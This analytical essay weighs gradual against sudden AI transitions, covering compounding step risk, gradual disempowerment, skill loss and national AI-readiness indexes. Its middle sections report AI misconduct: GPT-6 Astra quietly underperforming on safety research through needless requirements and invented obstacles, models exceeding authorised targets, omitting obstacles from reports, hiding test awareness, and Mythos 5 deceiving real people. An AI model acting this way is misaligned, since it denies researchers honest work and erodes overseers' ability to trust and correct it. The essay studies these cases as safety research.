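Suppose that moving to general AI in one jump carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Developers instead take ten steps, each a tenth of the size and with a 2 percent risk if the earlier ones have gone well. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. The total risk is therefore about 18 percent, only slightly lower than the risk of the single jump.

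If each of n steps carries a risk r, the total risk is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table shows the total risk for ten steps.

| Risk at each step | Total risk over ten steps |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 2% |

Taking smaller steps substantially reduces the total risk only if halving the size of a step cuts its risk by more than half. This could happen if developers learn from each step. If the first step carries a 2 percent risk and learning cuts the risk by a fifth with each step after that, the total risk over ten steps is about 9 percent. But each new system is also more capable. If that raises the risk by a fifth each time and nobody learns anything useful, the total is about 42 percent.

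If Harms is right about the decisive test, the risk is also concentrated in the step to the first system strong enough to take over. Most of the earlier steps could not end in disaster, because the systems would be too weak. Small steps would then help only by making the last safe system more like the first dangerous one, and so better practice for handling it.

### Can each generation of AI help align the next?

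OpenAI hopes that AI will reduce the risk by helping people align its successors. In March 2025 MIRI published a response to OpenAI's safety strategy, in a series whose pieces represent only their individual writers' views. The response calls this plan dangerous because nobody has solved the alignment problem, so nobody knows how to build an AI that will reliably try to solve it. OpenAI had said that a solution would require scientific breakthroughs, and an AI capable of making them might also be capable of causing a global catastrophe. Nobody knows what level of capability either would take, or how far apart the two levels are, if they differ at all.

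The plan can work only if AI becomes good enough to advance alignment research before it can overpower people, and if developers stay at that stage long enough to get the work done. The AI must also make an honest effort, or people must be able to tell when it does not. It need not be perfectly aligned, because researchers can use work from an assistant they distrust if they can check it. OpenAI attempted such checking by using AI-written critiques to find flaws, its example of a method that improves as AI does. But the response notes that this research dates from June 2022, a year before OpenAI acknowledged that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

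In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was making a poor effort on safety research. According to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, thezvi), the model added unnecessary requirements, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, meant to measure sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched models.

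OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one task look like safety research and the other like research into making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on the safety versions and about 16 percent on the others. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both versions.

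When OpenAI excluded open refusals, the gap narrowed only from 6 percentage points to 5. When it also excluded every case in which Astra's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It has not established the cause, but the gap was almost zero when reinforcement learning began and grew during that stage of training, which rewards a model for responses that score well.

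Soares said that such surprises show that developers do not understand their systems and should back off. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, offered a milder interpretation. Safety research often involves tasks that resemble the harmful requests models learn to refuse, such as building attacks in order to test defences. The resemblance may have been strong enough to make Astra do the work poorly, but not strong enough to make it refuse. If so, earlier safety training, based on a lesson from weaker models, caused the new failure in a stronger one.

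Hobbhahn's interpretation fits the evidence better than the idea that the model is deliberately undermining safety research, but the effect on a gradual transition could be much the same. If AI helps capability research more than safety research, alignment may fall further behind with each generation, whether or not the model intends it.

OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem in ordinary use, when it was only delaying their work by days, which is somewhat reassuring. But OpenAI's monitoring had mostly missed it. Switching to another model showed that the stalled project could be done, and researchers will lose that check once new models do work that neither people nor older models can do.

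The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a related change in Anthropic's systems. It gave models a record of work in which they appeared to have begun sabotaging safety research, then observed whether they continued. When Claude Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning conflicted with its account of the work in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why. Because the situations were artificial, the figures are weak evidence of how often models sabotage real research.

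### Did lessons transfer between models in 2026?

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, reports one success for learning by deployment. During limited internal use, a model that could work on a problem for a long time failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment, but the next day it disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

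The company also learned from that attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Other comparisons between the two models are less encouraging. The table combines OpenAI's results with OpenAI and UK AISI results reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

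| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Serious signs of misalignment in over 54,000 simulated internal tasks (OpenAI) | – | About half as many as Sol |
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software that was not part of its task (UK AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Altered its visible reasoning when instructed to (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

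The tests in the first and third rows measure similar things but have opposite results. OpenAI designed its test around an incident it already understood, and Astra passed. UK AISI tested a different situation, and Astra overstepped its limits more than four times as often as Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though UK AISI ran fewer tests on it. Astra often acknowledged the limits of the task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. It overstepped them much less when researchers stated that anything not listed was off limits, so clearer instructions can prevent some of these failures.

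One explanation is that developers fix the failure they have seen but not its cause. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that iterative development can work if it uncovers the underlying problem, but becomes a "time bomb" if developers only patch each symptom. A lesson about an underlying cause is much more likely to hold for the next model.

Alignment also does not improve steadily as models become more capable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that GPT-6.1 was better at completing complex tasks, but OpenAI withheld it because it was worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable in describing what it had done. Testing caught the problem before release, as supporters of small steps would hope. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out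 known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had warned at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### When models recognise a test

Good test results are reassuring only if models behave the same way outside tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its reasoning that it might be in a test, according to the AI publication Transformer. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this made its own tests less useful. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of this awareness. UK AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that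 several of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

A model may recognise a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure this by examining models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. But Anthropic said little about how much the choices changed, or whether they became better or worse, so nobody can work out how far to discount the model's good results.

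Models also do not always say when they suspect they are being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Anyone counting only those mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

This is a problem for Christiano's argument as well as for testers. Small steps help if the last system before a dangerous one shows how the dangerous one will behave. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its developers may learn only how it behaves in tests. None of the 2026 findings shows a model hiding a plan to take over, but they show that tests are becoming less informative as models improve.

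A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to compromise software by deceiving real people outside the exercise. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported that the attempts failed and UK AISI had not seen such behaviour before. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

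## Can slow change do harm of its own?

People could lose control of their society without any AI attacking them. If AI takes over work and decisions a little at a time, governments and companies may stop needing the people they serve, small harms may build up, and old skills may disappear. Critics of the gradual path think a sudden transition would not have these dangers. But a danger counts against the gradual path only if reaching the same AI faster would avoid or reduce it. Otherwise, it is a reason to worry about advanced AI in general.

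### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument of this kind. It says that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and so has some reason to keep them fed, educated and loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the influence that comes from being needed in this way because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

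AI could remove people's influence over society step by step. Firms replace workers with cheaper AI, and those that refuse lose business to their competitors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, so the early stages may look like ordinary competition between workers. Pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of US output, and people who lose their wages also lose much of their influence over what the economy produces. The government then raises its revenue from AI profits and depends less on its citizens' work and goodwill. Automated police and armies weaken another check on the government, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could also change culture by continuing to spread ideas that used to die out with the communities they ruined.

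Each change also weakens the defences against the others. If the state taxes AI to support unemployed citizens, they rely on it for income even though it no longer relies on them for revenue. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against limits on it. People might end up prosperous but without power, or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. All of this could happen without any AI planning it, with each system doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI and limiting its autonomy, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, since countries that adopt them would fall behind those that don't.

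Their closest real-world comparison is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens' work. Such governments tend to be less answerable to their people. The comparison is better evidence that citizens would lose political influence than that they would become destitute. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. That supports the paper's more sensible conclusion, that governments should introduce AI taxes early, while they still need their citizens.

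Wages may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise during early automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. To see why, suppose an economy has 100 workers and 300 machines, each able to do one unit of work a day, and every product requires all kinds of work in fixed proportions.

| Share of work only people can do | Daily output | Daily pay per worker |
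|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 30% | 333 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 400 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the number of people limits output and some machines stand idle, so workers can claim the whole gain. In the last row, the economy needs only 40 people for the work that machines cannot do. The other 60 have to compete with machines, which pulls everyone's pay down to what a machine earns. A finance ministry that tracked wages would see them rise until shortly before they collapsed.

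Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff speeds predicts a transition of a few years, doubts that this process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if nobody earns wages, income still goes to the people who own the machines. Governments could also tax more than half of AI income and redistribute it. If AI systems honestly served their owners, the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would foresee the danger and have strong reason to coordinate against it. Davidson guesses that a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as AI disempowering everyone after researchers have solved alignment.

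*Also very rough response*, by a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, replies that people can keep formal power while losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over them. Someone who lives entirely on investments also depends heavily on the state to protect those investments, because they may starve if they lose their savings and cannot work. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to them.

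Davidson's objection makes it look less likely that all humans will be disempowered, but most people would be little better off if a small elite held power instead of machines. Someone who owns no capital and cannot sell their labour would lose about as much influence either way.

### Small harms that add up

Society might also weaken gradually and then collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive risk is an abrupt event on a huge scale, such as a superintelligence seizing power, in which the effects of one system spread almost everywhere. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions caused by many AI systems. Each disruption damages some part of society and makes the next one harder to absorb, until some trigger causes a collapse from which society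 cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made it hard to agree on basic facts, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely and have lost their trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and people who believe nothing they hear will not cooperate with efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail under the strain, and governments busy with crises at home cannot stop regional conflicts from growing into wars.

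Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh's answer to this objection is that the modern world is far more interconnected, as shown by the way COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread worldwide within weeks, but economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that such a crisis would be permanent. The scenario explains how harms that look unrelated could combine, but it does not establish how likely this is. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the idea.

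### What if people resist?

In both accounts, society moves towards disaster with little resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) considers this their main weakness. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI displaces may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers, because many are skilled professionals.

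Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. The outcome could differ between countries, since the European Union's social protections might soften job losses, while China's government could control both the use of AI and what the public hears about it. People might also react to superhuman AI before it arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which these reactions become strong enough to redirect its development. If many people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their response could then help prevent it.

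Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is implausible, but overstates how much the two accounts ignore resistance. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, which they expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress. A larger problem for Jedlička's argument is that resistance can fail, as the Luddites' did against the power loom. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising might entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the disempowerment scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

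A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people have the most leverage early, when the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička's critique therefore gives good reason to expect a struggle with several possible outcomes, but much less reason to expect people to win it.

Unrest among displaced workers could also do damage long before general AI exists. In economic models, these workers usually retrain, wait or leave the workforce, but in practice they may also riot or elect a government that promises to punish whoever they blame. A government occupied with a political crisis has less attention for AI safety, although public anger could also force it to regulate AI.

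### Dependence that is costly to undo

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. They might keep the technical means but be unable to use them without doing too much harm. According to the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a bipartisan bill in Congress would force technology companies to build an off switch into their AI systems. But a hospital whose staff had forgotten how to work without AI would hesitate to let anyone use that switch.

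Organisations have little reason to preserve the human alternative to AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once AI does a job more cheaply than a person, after allowing for risk, an organisation that minimises costs will not switch back unless conditions change. This result is almost true by definition, but it helps identify what could reverse the decision, such as new regulation, better-trained workers or the discovery that the AI is riskier than it seemed.

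Some evidence suggests that skills fade quickly. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study in which experienced doctors used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths during colonoscopies. When they went back to working without it, their detection rate was 21 percent lower than before. In another study, students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower on an unaided exam than students who had not. The gap disappeared when the AI gave hints instead of answers.

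Park and colleagues built a model of this process. H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the model, people gain skill through learning, which requires practice and goes faster for those who already have some skill. They lose it through forgetting, which increases with delegation. People delegate more when AI outperforms them and when others delegate. In simulations, average skill stayed above 0.8 as long as AI was less than 80 percent as capable as an expert. It fell to 0.59 when AI reached 85 percent of expert capability, and to 0.16 at 90 percent. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI left skill 92 percent higher than in the standard simulation.

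The evidence for the threshold is weak. By Park and colleagues' measure, GPT-4 passed it in March 2023, but the studies they cite show partial losses in particular skills and no general collapse. They also used a single observation to estimate how fast people forget each skill, so a good fit does little to support the threshold.

Their equation also doesn't support the claim that lost skill is almost impossible to recover. They estimate a recovery time of about 100/α from how slowly learning starts from zero, but learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation shows that if everyone stopped using AI, they would recover half of full skill in about 4.6/α and 90 percent in about 6.7/α. The bigger obstacle in the model is that people have no reason to give up AI that outperforms them. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds, in a similar model, that adding a small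 penalty for delegation helps more people keep their skills.

### More actors, and perhaps one winner

A longer transition gives dangerous capabilities more time to spread. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold a year. At that rate, a dangerous capability would be 16 times cheaper by the time strong defences arrive if they take two years, and about a million times cheaper if they take ten. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, small laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Defenders can use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability becomes widely available, but a slow transition helps them only if they finish before the buffer runs out.

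Some people, including Cotton-Barratt and Ord, have suggested that rival systems would limit the damage if one system turned treacherous. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a multipolar outcome, in which many actors control advanced AI, partly because developers would license their systems widely. But copies of one model would share its faults, so the protection depends on the number of independent designs.

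Having many competitors may also weaken safety. Addison (2021), in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, feared a race to the bottom. Suppose safe AI costs 10 percent more to build. A handful of small laboratories might agree to pay, but executives who have competed hard to lead a trillion-dollar company would fight to keep 10 percent of its budget. Large companies might also capture the governments meant to regulate them. One commenter replied that a slow takeoff makes small accidents more likely, which could frighten customers and regulators into demanding safety. Another thought the outcome would depend on how much extra time and computing safety required. Every developer might accept 1 percent more training time, but few would accept a hundredfold increase in computing and three extra years of tests.

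A multipolar world might not stay multipolar. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that even a slow takeoff could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world. He reasoned that a technological lead of about 30 years would have been enough during the industrial era. If AI brings similar change 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks to between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads that long, and they can keep their best ideas secret for a few years more easily than a country could for 30.

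Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Leads shrink in calendar time as progress speeds up. Suppose a company is a year ahead when everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, mostly because of ideas that all of them can use. Its rivals can now make up that year of progress in about five weeks, while the lead needed for world domination is still three years. If every company kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would stay a year ahead, which is still too little.

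The correction makes a decisive lead much less likely in a slow takeoff, but it does not rule one out. Kokotajlo thought a company that produced 30 percent of the relevant research at the start might still gain one. A company could also gain control of a government through lobbying rather than war. Christiano doubted that a company could pull so far ahead but agreed that a major country might. Openness about research would make such leads harder to keep. Kokotajlo's more recent policy plan, *AI 2040*, has the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to avoid a race, according to Lawfare.

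### Which harms does slowness cause?

A longer transition may spread a fixed amount of harm over more years, or it may add years of harm. Suppose a society can repair two serious disruptions a year. If the transition causes 20 disruptions however long it lasts, a four-year transition leaves 12 unrepaired and a ten-year transition leaves none. But if AI causes three disruptions every year until strong defences exist, a four-year transition leaves four unrepaired and a ten-year transition leaves ten.

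Job losses mostly fit the first case, since AI eventually replaces the same jobs at either speed. Attacks by criminals and terrorists fit the second, because the attackers can try again every year. The table shows which case each objection fits.

| Objection | Would a faster transition reduce the harm? |
|---|---|
| Institutions stop needing people | No, they would stop needing them sooner |
| Small harms accumulate | Only if they recur every year and society cannot keep up with repairs |
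| People lose their skills | Partly, because experienced workers would still be available for a few years |
| Dangerous capabilities spread | Yes, if stronger AI quickly brings effective defences |
| Job losses cause unrest | Probably not, because more people would lose work at once |
| Competition weakens safety | Partly, because fewer rivals would have time to join, but the leaders would still race |
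| One actor gains a decisive lead | No, a sudden jump would make this easier |

Gradual disempowerment is the most serious objection on the list, but it comes from AI's ability to replace people, which does not depend on the speed of the transition. Slow change only removes the obvious moment to refuse and risks letting people get used to each loss. Davidson argues that it would also let people study the problem as it unfolds and use AI to help solve it, and therefore suggests leaving most of the work until later. That advice is risky if people's influence shrinks while they wait.

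The spread of dangerous capabilities is the strongest example of harm from slow change, and the loss of skills is a weaker one. Neither is a strong reason to prefer a sudden transition. Shortening the period when many people have dangerous AI but defences are weak would also bring much stronger AI sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. Even in a slow transition, developers can restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities, and hospitals and airlines can require staff to practise regularly without AI.

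## How can a society's preparedness be defined and measured?

The claim that a country is prepared for AI is testable only if it specifies a threat, a level of AI capability and a date. For example, a testable claim might be that by January 2029, the country's hospitals could keep treating patients during a cyberattack by criminals whose AI finds software flaws as well as the best human hackers do. Even if that is true, the same claim could be false for 2027 or for an attack by a hostile state.

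Evidence that a society is prepared can concern plans, capacity or outcomes. A hospital may have a written plan for working without computers. Its capacity is whatever would let it follow the plan, such as paper forms, spare equipment and staff who have practised. The outcome is how many patients come to harm when the computers fail. Plans are easy to count, so they tend to earn credit in rankings. Outcomes are the best evidence, but nobody can observe how a society copes with general AI before general AI exists. Until then, assessments have to rely on estimates of capacity, which are useful only if capacity predicts outcomes.

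### Which preparations cannot wait

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought describe several kinds of problem that society cannot leave to superintelligence, even if it turns out to do what people want. They think some other problems can wait, because later AI could solve them more easily. For example, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until AI gets much better at finding them.

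Some problems arise before more capable AI could help solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any more capable system by the time it existed. Other problems arise later, but the chance to deal with them comes early. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives typically hold their positions for years, so the people in charge at the critical moment may take office well before it.

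Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. A country would probably rather have a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources than a 20 percent chance of all of them. The United States and China might therefore both agree now to share the gains from superintelligence, but once one of them had it, that country would no longer have a reason to agree.

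Early work can also let AI start helping sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that British and American civil servants in sensitive posts cannot easily use the strongest models available to the public. Slow procedures can persist even in an emergency. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

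A list of preparations should record how long each one takes and the deadline for completing it. Since nobody knows when general AI will arrive, the deadline may have to be an event instead of a date. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers.

### Where society can interrupt a harm

Preparedness also depends on how many chances people have to stop a harm once a dangerous capability exists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to its effects into five stages. The table follows the paper's example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

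| Stage | What happens | What could prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a capable model | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to it | Release the model in stages and remove abusive customers |
| Use | The criminal sends the emails | Avoidance: make staff contact details hard to find, and punish offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee lets the criminal into secret files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, limit access to the files |
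| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: keep misleading documents among the real ones |

The first two kinds of measure change the AI or who has it. Bernardi and colleagues call the other three adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. This definition separates a society's preparedness from the behaviour of AI companies. For example, a country that has suffered no attacks because companies kept a model private has not adapted to that model.

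Suppose that criminals with a certain AI system would attempt 1,000 break-ins a year, and that without any adaptation all of them would succeed, at a cost of $1 million each. Avoidance prevents 40 percent of the attempts, defence blocks 80 percent of the rest, and remedies halve the cost of those that succeed. The yearly loss falls from $1 billion to

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × $0.5 million = $60 million.

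Because the effects multiply, raising the share that defence blocks from 80 to 90 percent would halve the loss again. But if a better AI system let criminals make ten times as many attempts, the loss would rise to $600 million, even if every defence worked as well as before. A measure of preparedness therefore has to be defined for a particular level of AI capability.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that society will have to rely more on adaptation over time, because controls on AI itself get harder to apply as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 by 2024. Small teams can also strip the safeguards from downloadable models, and restrictions that stop terrorists from learning virology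 may also stop students from learning it.

The approach works less well for loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical posts, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies. That remedy assumes that the agencies still have the power to remove them. If a failure would leave people unable to respond, a society has to stop it earlier, and good remedies for other harms shouldn't raise its score.

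Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to keep adapting "resilience." Adapting requires identifying and assessing risks, finding and comparing responses, carrying out the best ones, and checking whether they work. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, so a country can be good at identifying risks and still be bad at acting on them. One measure of resilience could be the time from the first good evidence of a danger to a response that demonstrably works.

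### A trial assessment of Australia

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to turn these ideas into measurements. It uses three concepts from research on natural disasters, where planners also have to judge resilience before a shock. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society easier to harm. Coping capacity is the society's ability to respond and recover straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity consists of policies that reduce the risk over the following years.

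Nobody can observe these directly, so Gandhi and colleagues propose indicators for each. The table gives a selection for the two threats they cover.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of businesses that have had incidents | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install security updates | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines; training for first responders |
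| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; AI that finds and fixes flaws | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; shared monitoring of threats; public readiness |

National income, the strength of the state, and peace and democracy count towards vulnerability for both threats.

The categories overlap. For instance, hospital beds appear under vulnerability, but they also help a country cope with an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did not respond. This definition would have removed the overlap, but they thought it would be too hard to apply.

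Applying the framework to Australia, using public data, shows how far plans and capacity can diverge. The International Telecommunication Union places Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, yet only 15 percent of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia has had a national health plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents since 2018, but a 2019 article found that the defence force's health command had run no course on chemical and biological casualties since 2012. In a later survey of six Queensland hospitals, only two had held such training in the previous year.

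Other indicators are hard to interpret. About 30 percent of Australian businesses with ten or more employees reported cyber incidents, compared with an average of about 20 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australian firms may have weaker defences, attract more criminals, or be better at noticing attacks. The framework uses the number of software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of security professionals, though most developers do other work. One entry is a grade of B-minus against a NATO standard, apparently awarded by the AI model Claude.

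Gandhi and colleagues listed specific weaknesses in Australia's resilience, including medical stockpiles, the screening of DNA orders, and security practices across government. They gave no overall score because they had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor collected comparable data for other countries. A score would also have required weighing different protections against each other, and it is far from obvious how many hospital beds make up for a lack of DNA screening. A list is more useful to a minister than a score because it shows what to fix.

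The framework specifies threats, but not a level of AI capability or a date. It also leaves out loss of control, because Gandhi and colleagues thought researchers had not yet defined that risk well enough to assess a society's capacity to handle it. They suggest that AI companies could use such assessments to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in each country. This approach is risky when the threat is cyberattacks, because someone in a well-defended country could use a loosely restricted model to attack a poorly defended one.

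### Why national AI rankings disagree

Several organisations publish overall scores for how ready countries are for AI. If these scores measured the same thing well, they would largely agree. However, the summary of *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, reports average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent among seven leading indexes, where 100 percent would be a perfect linear relationship. At those levels, one index accounts for about 11 to 22 percent of the variation in another (the square of the correlation).

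*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a working paper, gives the individual comparisons. The higher average covers five indexes. Adding two newer ones, on AI governance and responsible AI, lowers it to 33 percent.

| Indexes compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights (government use of AI) and IMF (economic adjustment to AI) | 0.93 |
| Tortoise Media (commercial AI) and Stanford (AI research) | 0.88 |
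| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise Media and OECD (digital technology in general) | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (human rights) and Stanford | −0.44 |

Levy Yeyati gives five reasons why the indexes disagree. They define readiness differently, and they rely on data that is easy to collect, such as patents, strategies and documents in English. Their figures are often years old. They apply the same standards to Norway and Nigeria, although a poor country may need AI that works offline more than it needs venture capital. Each index also reflects a view of what a country should want from AI, and governments then change their policies to suit it.

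That last effect could do the most damage to preparedness. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI aimed for a ranking among the top 15 countries. Levy Yeyati also mentions anecdotal evidence that some Latin American governments published AI strategies, often in English, to gain recognition in the rankings, even when they had almost no money to carry them out. An index that rewards plans can therefore lead governments to publish more of them without adding any capacity.

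The low average correlation is weaker evidence against the indexes than it looks, because nobody should expect a measure of research output to match a measure of human rights. Stanford's index also covers only 36 countries, and comparing fairly similar countries tends to lower a correlation. A better reason for doubt is that even the scores for innovation and research, which appear in six of the seven indexes, correlate at only 58 percent on average.

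High agreement between indexes can be misleading too. Levy Yeyati distinguishes readiness, the capacity to adopt AI now, from preparedness, the capacity to adapt to the changes it brings. By that distinction, Oxford Insights measures readiness, because it covers whether a government could use AI in public services, including its data rules, purchasing systems and staff knowledge. The IMF measures something closer to preparedness, including digital infrastructure, workers' skills, regulation and social protection. A country with skilled officials and rigid labour markets ought to score much better with Oxford Insights than with the IMF, yet the two sets of scores are almost interchangeable.

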